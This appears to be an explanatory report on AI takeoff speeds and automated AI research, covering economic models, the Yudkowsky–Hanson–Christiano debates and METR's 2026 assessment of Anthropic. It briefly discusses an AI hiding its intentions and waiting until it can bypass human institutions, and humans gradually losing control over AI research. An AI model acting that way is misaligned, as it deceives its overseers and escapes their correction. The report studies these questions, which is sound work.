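The middle row affects how to read estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues count both people and chips as research effort, so with these exponents their r of 1 becomes 0.55 when only labour grows. Their highest value, 2.1, becomes about 1.2, which is still enough for acceleration. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already covers only cognitive work, so it does not need this reduction.

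### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ from what companies bought. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company has a reason to use more compute per employee. The size of that response gives σ:

ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If wages double relative to compute prices and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. The data had 27 observations, each covering one year between 2014 and 2024 at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

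This calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then repeated it with a different research input, the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its leading models, and got −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

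The results differ because leading models grew so much. Computation became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that they were substituting it for labour. But an experiment the size of a leading model can become more expensive even as computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation falls to a tenth while a leading model comes to need 1,000 times as much, such an experiment costs 100 times as much as before. If companies still spend a growing share of their budgets on computation, they apparently cannot replace these experiments with labour.

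The data do not clearly favour either version. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. The first version's estimate is also less stable. With data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49, with enough uncertainty that the true value could be below 1. With a different calculation of compute prices, σ falls to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements. The second version's estimate stayed below 0.2 in every check.

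But its stability may be misleading. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments implies a ratio of nine to one, although that estimate counts more kinds of work as experiments. A wrong ratio would do little harm if it stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong. Their assumption holds constant the number of full-size experiments, one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure.

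In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. That would be expensive, so a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of assigning more people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' estimates would have to be very accurate, because doubling labour speeds up progress by 33% in the CES example with σ = 0.5 and by 46% in the Cobb–Douglas example, yet the two have completely different implications for a hundredfold increase in labour.

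### Getting more out of the same chips

The ceiling in the CES example depends on the number of useful experiments, which is determined by research methods as well as the number of chips. If better methods let researchers learn ten times as much from each chip, the ceiling would rise from 2 to 20 times the present rate of progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several ways AI might do this, including learning more from small experiments and making experiments cheaper with better software.

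Small experiments could greatly reduce the compute that AI research needs. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run 1,000 tests with the compute for one full-size test. But researchers already extrapolate from small models, and Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that ever smaller tests were enough.

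The gain from choosing better experiments has a clear limit. If one experiment in ten produces a useful result and better judgement raises that to two in ten, a company gets twice as many useful results from the same chips. Perfect judgement would produce ten times the original number, and after that the company would need more chips or experiments that use less compute. AI could also save compute by stopping failing experiments early, which doesn't require knowing in advance which ideas are good.

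If experiments stay the same size, code that runs twice as fast eases the computing bottleneck by letting a company run twice as many. But the company can also use the faster code to train a better leading model. Whitfill and Wu point out that if both benefit equally, the number of experiments the company can run at the new model's scale stays the same. So whether efficient code removes the bottleneck depends on whether research requires tests at the scale of the latest models or only at some fixed size.

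Scale may well matter, since better algorithms have so far helped large training runs more than small ones. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability depends on algorithm quality A and training compute T:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, capability rises from 10 to 100 as A improves from 1 to 10. After that, better algorithms make no difference until the company gets more training compute. The example is deliberately extreme, and the paper also offers a less discouraging explanation for the historical pattern. Companies may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected to keep buying chips. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for methods that work well at a fixed size.

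*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also mentions research that depends less on compute, and improvements that require no experiments. AlphaEvolve's improvement to matrix-multiplication code is close to the second kind, since a computer can check the code without training a model. It is unclear how much progress such work can produce. These replies make a permanent ceiling at twice the present rate hard to believe, but they do not show that experiments will get cheaper as fast as AI labour grows.

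### Work that still waits for people

Research can also slow down at tasks that AI does badly or that a company reserves for people. Consider a project that takes ten months, nine of them spent on work that AI can do ten times as fast. Those nine months shrink to 0.9, but the last month stays the same. The project now takes 1.9 months, so it is about 5.3 times as fast. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

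where p is the share of the original time that AI can shorten and s is how many times faster AI makes it. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The arithmetic in the 50% row is the same as in the CES example with σ = 0.5, except that the slow half of the work replaces the fixed compute. In the 90% row, making the AI another ten times faster less than doubles the overall speed. Reducing the slow part from 10% to 1% gives the same gain at first and also raises the maximum overall speed tenfold.

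The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work and that the slow part cannot overlap with the rest. Companies can avoid some of the delay by choosing projects with fewer slow steps, or by working on several at once. People whose other tasks have disappeared can also speed up some of the remaining work, such as reviewing code, but extra people don't shorten the wait for a training run.

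Evidence on what work AI cannot yet do is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. They cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found AI had weaknesses in both choosing and carrying out research. They also note that a company may keep people in jobs that AI could do, because of regulation or because new methods take time to spread.

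The share of tasks that only people can do will probably shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this effect of greater capability separately from greater efficiency, which lets the same chips do more AI research. In the model, the tasks are complements, so efficiency alone brings diminishing returns.

The second effect can be strong or weak. Suppose only people can do 10% of the work. Amdahl's law then limits the speed-up to 10 times. If each doubling of technology halves that share, the limit rises to 20 times, then 40, and the remaining human work may never hold back progress for long. If each doubling cuts the share by only 10%, the limit rises to about 11 times after one doubling and 12 after two. The model covers only one of the two bottlenecks because it leaves out experiment compute, a topic for later research.

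### Software, chip technology and chip production

If experiments turn out to be the main constraint, progress continues, but its speed depends on the supply of computing power. That supply is growing quickly even without automated research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth for the world's AI chips. AI could also help increase the supply, so Davidson and colleagues at Forethought distinguish three feedback loops.

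In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as the chip designer Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes chip-printing machines. The resulting chips each do more computation, so AI systems running on them can do more research on the next chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials, so the number of chips grows as well.

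| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it could sustain acceleration alone | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about three months | About 50% | 10^12 to 10^13 times |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making a large stock of new chips, many months | About 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Building factories, years | About 80% | 10^5 times with energy captured on Earth |

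Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. The loops most likely to accelerate also have the longest delays. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so chip production needs only a small additional gain from better technology to accelerate, but the first rounds would still take years. For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues cite historical data in which each doubling of research inputs led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though they expect a lower return when only the cognitive inputs grow.

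A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but making the hundreds of thousands of chips a company needs takes longer. Davidson and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that making as many chips as already existed would take about a year. The more recent growth figure of 3.3 times a year implies a doubling every seven months, so the delay may now be shorter. A company could also shorten it by giving leading training runs a larger share of the new chips.

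Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because AI companies can record their own work as training data and test the results on a computer. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that experts pass on in person. Chip production also needs advanced robots. In one of their scenarios, software improves effective compute about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down. Progress later accelerates again as AI improves and makes more chips, but slowly at first because of factory delays. In another scenario, the burst is larger and produces technology that shortens those delays before software progress runs out.

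### AI in chip design

Part of the chip technology loop is already operating. In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom presented Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, built to run trained language models (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI reported in August that earlier models had helped the team design the chip and get it working, and that its latest models were helping to optimise and program it.

OpenAI published a more detailed account, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, in November 2026. It reports that the company's models had improved circuits used in Jalapeño and that the company was applying the same approach to hardware from the chip maker AMD. The models rewrite the code that describes a circuit without changing what the circuit is meant to do. Design software then checks whether the circuit still works, how much area it takes up and whether it is fast enough, as Hardwareluxx's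 *KI optimiert KI-Chips* explains. This process suits the propose-and-test loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors, because a computer can judge each change before anyone makes a chip.

The changes reduced the area of the logic cells by 13% in Jalapeño's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit, the parts that do most of the arithmetic. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Hardwareluxx notes that these savings apply only to individual blocks of the chip. If the vector unit took up a quarter of the chip, making it 13% smaller would free about 3% of the total area.

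For AMD's next flagship graphics chip, the models improved some circuits by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD has included some of the improved circuits in a design it has sent for manufacturing. The 14% applies to individual circuits on that combined measure, not to the speed of the chip. Even if the whole chip improved by that much, AMD would need more than five such gains in a row to double its efficiency. OpenAI says the work achieved about a year's worth of progress in under five months. That would be at least 2.4 times the usual speed, but the comparison depends on the company's own judgement of what engineers would have achieved in a year.

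OpenAI also tested its models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, a design scored zero if it did not work or took up more than 16 times the original area, and the best design scored 1. A GPT-6 Astra model did best. The models got better results designing a processor from its written specification than improving existing code, which suggests that they can do more than refine human designs. But these processors are tiny compared with an AI chip, and the test did not include manufacturing.

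It is harder to tell how much AI shortened the development of Jalapeño itself, partly because there was no comparable team working without AI. OpenAI says the chip went from design to production in nine months, with help from its models. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the start of design work to mid-2024, so the nine months probably cover only part of the project.

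Even a finished chip design takes time to reach researchers. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI expected small deployments of Jalapeño around the end of 2026 and a wider rollout in 2027. The chip is not designed for training new models, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and other suppliers. Jalapeño could therefore run more AI researchers, but it would free up compute for training experiments only by taking over other work from chips that can train models.

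## The arguments for a sudden and for a gradual takeoff

The argument for a sudden takeoff is older than any program that rewrote its own heuristics. Good published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He was in favour of building such a machine, and Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. Good reasons from two premises to a conclusion:

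1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

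The premises imply that the machine could find a better design. They don't imply that it would find one quickly, or that the one after that would come sooner. Suppose each machine gets through 10% more design work per month than the machine that designed it, and the first design takes three months. The pace then depends on how much harder each new design is than the last:

| Extra work for each new design | Time for the fiftieth design | Time for all fifty |
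|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 days | 5 years |
| 15% | 2.2 years | 45 years |

Both rows fit Good's premises, but only the top one looks like an explosion, even though the fiftieth new machine in each is more than 100 times as good a designer as the original.

Good also compares the machine with one person at a time. Thousands of people with huge stocks of chips now work on improving AI, so a machine that was better at the work than any one of them could still make slower progress than all of them together. To make faster progress, it would have to work much faster than a person or run as many copies as there are people.

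### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the missing step in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and later material. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Yudkowsky's central argument is that the brain stayed fixed throughout human progress, whereas an AI that can redesign itself would have no such fixed part. He therefore thought the steady growth of human technology was a poor guide to what would happen after such an AI was built.

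He gave other reasons to expect sudden jumps. One insight can make a whole class of problems easy, as algebra does for puzzles that would otherwise each need a separate trick. Also, if AI is held back by a missing idea, the world may already have far more computing power than the first capable AI needs, and the AI could expand onto it at once. This second argument is less persuasive for companies already short of chips, although the chips that trained a model can run many copies of it after training ends.

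Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving system should either stall or improve explosively. Gradual improvement would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate, which he considered unlikely. The table below uses the growth model from earlier in this report to check this. It assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, that λ is 0.6 and that r stays constant. It stops at 43 doublings, the ceiling that Davidson and colleagues estimate for software.

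| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 doublings | About 4 years | About 10 years |
| All 43 doublings | About 7 years | About 1,300 years |

The two courses differ as much as Yudkowsky expected over 43 doublings, but neither is an explosion or a stall over the first ten. So a fairly wide range of returns gives a gentle start, at least in this model, and a system could make a great deal of progress before anyone could tell which course it was on.

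### Hanson's case for many small gains

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools that help improve other tools are common, and favourable conditions sometimes set off a burst of mutual improvement. But he argued that such bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

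Hanson's real-life example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson did not think a few more key insights would have helped, because in his view most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

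Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. A mouse speeds up editing the plans for a better mouse, but helps little with the harder job of thinking of one. Hanson did not see why AI systems should build up a larger advantage this way than human teams with good tools.

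Yudkowsky and Hanson also interpret Eurisko's history differently. Yudkowsky thought its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. Hanson accepted Lenat's own conclusion that programs learn slowly because they know so little. If capability depends mostly on a large stock of knowledge and skills, a clever design change can't replace the work of acquiring them.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best project would be ahead of its competitors. The gap widens when competitors have very different resources or quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when quality depends on many small choices, competitors share standards, or information leaks so that others can copy the leader. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier major innovations mainly because information had come to leak much more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with the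 whole list but put most weight on how fast a leader could turn its advantage into a larger one.

Hanson thought that a new era of growth might double the world economy in about a month, but he doubted that one small team could bring it about alone.

Language models provide evidence for both sides. They depend on enormous amounts of human text, which supports Hanson's view that ability comes from accumulated content, and several companies have built comparable systems. But the models absorbed that content through one general training method, without experts having to work through each subject in turn. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the game-playing program AlphaGo, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3 were all evidence against Hanson's position, and that events had been more extreme than he himself had expected.

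### Christiano's slightly worse AI

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* section by section, and the two then argued about it in an online chat. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is the fullest record of their disagreement.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, and would affect economic growth and military power nearly as much as the better one. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement should come before one that is great at it. If some system could improve itself beyond all control in a day, Christiano said, then an earlier system could have done the same in a month, and would have done so first.

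Christiano also argued that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not when it is thousands of times faster. If people contribute 100 units of progress a year, and AI's contribution starts at 1 and doubles every year, AI passes them in the seventh year, when its output is still doubling once a year. He expected that at some point AI would make the whole field of AI research twice as productive. The next doubling might then take six months, and the one after that three.

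The argument for a gradual takeoff is partly economic. If an AI that could take over the world is worth training, then one that costs half as much and would only transform the world was probably worth training six months earlier. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump in performance to a large laboratory taking up work that individual programmers had been doing. He expected no similar jump in a field where companies had already spent trillions of dollars and made the easy improvements.

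He allowed one exception, which was that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then changed their minds. He was not certain about the rest of his view either, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

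### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepted that there is always some earlier, weaker version of a technology, but objected that it may exist only briefly and may have hardly any effect. For example, a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed about an hour before the first one that could. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled 10% as many transactions.

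He also used the chain reaction as his answer on self-improvement. The multiplication factor of a pile is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Two piles with nearly identical designs can behave very differently if one has a factor just below 1 and the other just above it. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 370 after 1,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 2,700. After 10,000 generations, the first pile has essentially none left and the second has about 22 million.

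The comparison with a nuclear pile illustrates well how a continuous change in design can produce a sharp change in behaviour. But the pile's change seems sudden to people largely because its generations last well under a second. If training a new AI system takes three months and each generation is 1.001 times as capable as the last, the total gain over ten years is about 4%. The comparison therefore works better for changes an AI can make and test in minutes, such as edits to its scaffold, than for changes that need a long training run.

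A pile also shows measurable signs that it is close to becoming self-sustaining. One extra neutron eventually leads to a total of about 10 neutrons if the multiplication factor is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. The physicists who built the first pile in Chicago in 1942 used this rise to predict when it would become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a roughly equivalent factor for AI research, a loop strength of 0.56, at which the loop multiplies an outside gain by about 2.3. Repeated measurements could show the loop approaching the threshold, unless a single new method took it from well below the threshold to well above it.

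Yudkowsky also expected few visible effects before a takeoff because regulation and institutions hold back most uses of new technology. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly speed up the vaccine's release. In the scenario he considered most likely, the world economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until an AI can bypass those barriers altogether. An AI that could hide most but not all of its intentions would also have a reason to wait.

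This undermines Christiano's use of economic output as the sign of a coming takeoff. It is a weaker objection to the argument about AI research, where a company can use a new tool on its own code without asking a regulator. In the same exchange, Christiano predicted crude coding assistants, then slightly less crude ones, and a large increase in coding speed before any takeoff. That prediction has been fairly accurate so far, and Anthropic says Claude now writes most of the company's merged code. But Yudkowsky had said he would not be very surprised by stagnation or by a massive leap, so the prediction's accuracy does little to refute him.

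### What the chimpanzee comparison can show

Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar structure, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. Advocates of a sudden takeoff take this as evidence that a modest improvement in a mind can enormously increase what it can do. If they are right, a modest improvement in an AI might also make it far more capable.

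Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so the ability to develop technology could change very quickly once selection happened to favour it. AI developers try to make every system as useful as possible, so he expected the usefulness of AI to rise more smoothly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also argues that evolution can't select for skills that will only become useful many generations later, and that it acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups.

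Christiano also argued that the prior probability of his explanation limits how much the jump from chimpanzees to humans can count as evidence that intelligence improves in jumps. If his explanation is true, the jump is unsurprising even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that intelligence improves in jumps, or odds of 1 to 4. If Christiano's explanation has a prior probability of 30%, this evidence can multiply those odds by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which would raise the belief to 45%. If the prior probability is only 10%, the limit is a factor of 10, and the belief can rise to 71%.

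Yudkowsky thought that such explanations often deserve a low prior, since people devise them to excuse evidence against their theory. He also argued that what evolution selected for doesn't matter. A small number of genetic changes to an ape brain, selected for tasks like chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals, also enabled chemistry and metallurgy. So in some designs a small addition opens many fields at once, and AI developers could find one too. In another exchange with Christiano, he described this as a level above which things take off as they did when humans emerged from earlier hominids. Christiano answered that researchers can measure how well AI makes further AI progress without human help, and that he expects this measure to rise gradually, like other measures.

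The comparison supports the possibility of a threshold, but gives little indication of where AI would reach one or how fast it would cross it. Yudkowsky conceded that deliberate optimisation for generality should change the shape of the curve, and he found it very plausible that AI would first become general while still weaker than humans. Humans also took millions of years to evolve from apes, and most of their technology came much later, as people accumulated and shared knowledge. This later accumulation looks more like Hanson's account than Yudkowsky's.

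According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, large jumps in established technological trends are rare. The paper excludes cases in which a measure first rises from zero, such as the first working example of a machine. Yudkowsky's main examples are of that kind, including the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor and the first powered aeroplane. Whether the low rate applies to AI depends partly on whether general intelligence is an existing trend or something that no AI system yet has.

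### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement that events would settle before any takeoff, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives their forecasts for whether an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined in advance by its position and subject.

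A Google system reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, and in July 2025 both OpenAI and Google reported gold-level results. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of a prediction market's page, records that conceding required a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post says that he confirmed the result. But according to *hurtling through 2026*, all the models failed the sixth problem in 2025, so Christiano's low forecast for the hardest problem held up better.

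Yudkowsky had given the gold medal a probability of 16%, and Christiano 8%. If this were the only evidence and the forecasts fully represented their theories, someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, a gain of only about 10%. Christiano said that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, and that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much.

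Both men also thought gold unlikely. A forecast of 50% would have beaten Yudkowsky's by a factor of about three, which is more than the margin between his forecast and Christiano's. The result is better evidence that both underestimated AI's ability in mathematics than that one of them was right about takeoff.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He had also explained that it would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving. There was little trend to extrapolate, and a newcomer could easily make a large jump. The result also depended partly on luck in which problems were set. A commenter who had experience setting such contests pointed out that specialised software might have solved five of the six problems in 2015, without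 the general ability needed for the last one.

The step from silver in 2024 to gold in 2025 is compatible with rapid but continuous improvement, and the bet did not require a jump. A better test would have asked whether AI performance would depart sharply from an existing trend in an area where companies were already spending heavily, but Yudkowsky and Christiano failed to agree on one. Yudkowsky named events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world. Christiano was willing to bet on such fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before it was too late to collect.

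### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity published an essay distinguishing two kinds of recursion. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for further railways. Strong recursion would occur if a technology could plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. He describes weak recursion as normal in the history of technology and says that, as far as anyone knows, strong recursion has never happened.

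Its author sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion inside AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. METR had found faster progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people very often wrote the specifications. He wants laws to keep humans in practical control of AI development, with outside evaluators inside the companies, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. His employer would have a lot to lose from such a ban, but that does not make the distinction between weak and strong recursion wrong.

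The distinction between weak and strong recursion helps separate two claims that people often confuse. Hanson's cycles of mutually improving tools are weak recursion, while Good's machine, which designs its successor alone, is strong recursion. But the distinction concerns who is in control, not how fast progress is. Progress could still accelerate at a company where people choose every goal, or slow down under an AI that ran its own research. According to the essay itself, weak recursion could soon make AI improve faster than ever before.

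Many cases also fall between the two definitions. People might set the research agenda weekly, then monthly, and eventually approve plans they no longer fully understand. Each step would still formally count as weak recursion, but human direction would matter less and less. The iron comparison fits the early steps better than the later ones, because better iron never took over any of the smith's decisions.

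### Where the two sides part

The deepest disagreement is over whether ability at AI research has a threshold. Christiano expects that before any decisive system arrives, companies will be using systems that can do almost everything it does nearly as well. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive system might be the first to have some general core, or the first whose improvements sustain themselves. His view is compatible with years of useful AI products before that point, which makes it hard to test in advance. Christiano complained in 2021 that it predicted extraordinary events at the end but ruled out nothing beforehand.

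Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether one project could get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had succeeded with AlphaFold 2 because nobody else knew how to combine so many existing ideas. Christiano expected heavy investment to close such gaps. He predicted, for example, that competitors would erode Nvidia's large mark-up on chips, but OpenAI was still highly dependent on Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia is one company in a different part of the industry, but its example suggests that investment does not always close a gap quickly.

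The size of a lead also depends on the pace of progress. A project that is three months ahead is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. So even if takeoff starts gradually, with many similar competitors, one of them could still end up far ahead unless its methods leaked as quickly as it improved them.

The two sides disagree less about speed than the words "sudden" and "gradual" suggest. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a takeoff with no sudden jump, in which early AI systems speed up research a little and later ones do nearly all of it, so the last stages take far less time than the first. Christiano gives a similar example, in which successive doublings of research speed take 12, 6 and 3 months. If the pattern continues, the first four doublings take 22.5 months in total and the next six take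 about six weeks. The pattern can continue only if each doubling needs no more work than the last and nothing stops the intervals from shrinking. If no doubling could take less than a month, those six would take six months.

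## What has been measured inside AI companies

Christiano expected researchers to be able to measure AI's contribution to AI research as it grew, but a few companies hold most of the data needed to do this. Outsiders can test a model after its release, but they can't see what the company has built since, how much computing power went into it or how much of the work AI did. In the autumn of 2026, METR saw much of this information at Anthropic, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

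METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the evaluators worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models themselves.

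METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### A steeper line on the index

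The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A single exceptional model could produce a similar figure. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one model adds another 13 points at once. The index rises by 28 points that year, almost double the usual amount, then by 15 the next year. If the pace itself has changed, it rises by 28 again the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's assessment at length, writes that if we looked only at released models, one could argue that Claude Mythos was such a jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

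The unreleased models make that explanation less likely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three of them, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Three models in about four months are still a short record for judging whether the change will last.

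The confidence interval also leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Such an index puts models and tasks on one scale, so the number of points a model gains depends on how much harder the difficult tasks are assumed to be than the easy ones. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

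When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep and favour the lower estimate. Other companies may also tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would favour the higher estimate.

If Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would also look like an acceleration. The index could exaggerate Anthropic's overall progress, because its tasks have checkable answers and such tasks are the easiest for AI to practise on. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with the best models' scores close together near the maximum. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's evaluation of public models, released on 20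 November, describes the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

Some possible errors go the other way. METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly good, but the public data fit anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling.

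### What METR credits to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for most of it by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. This estimate is for the pace in October, not the whole year, since other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

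So far AI has mostly helped people do research. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Removing a day of coding saves most of the time on an experiment that runs for an hour, but very little on one that runs for a month.

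Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are much higher than the measured acceleration. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much more productive AI made them. The average for the best internal model in October was about 12 times, roughly double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as faster progress for the whole company.

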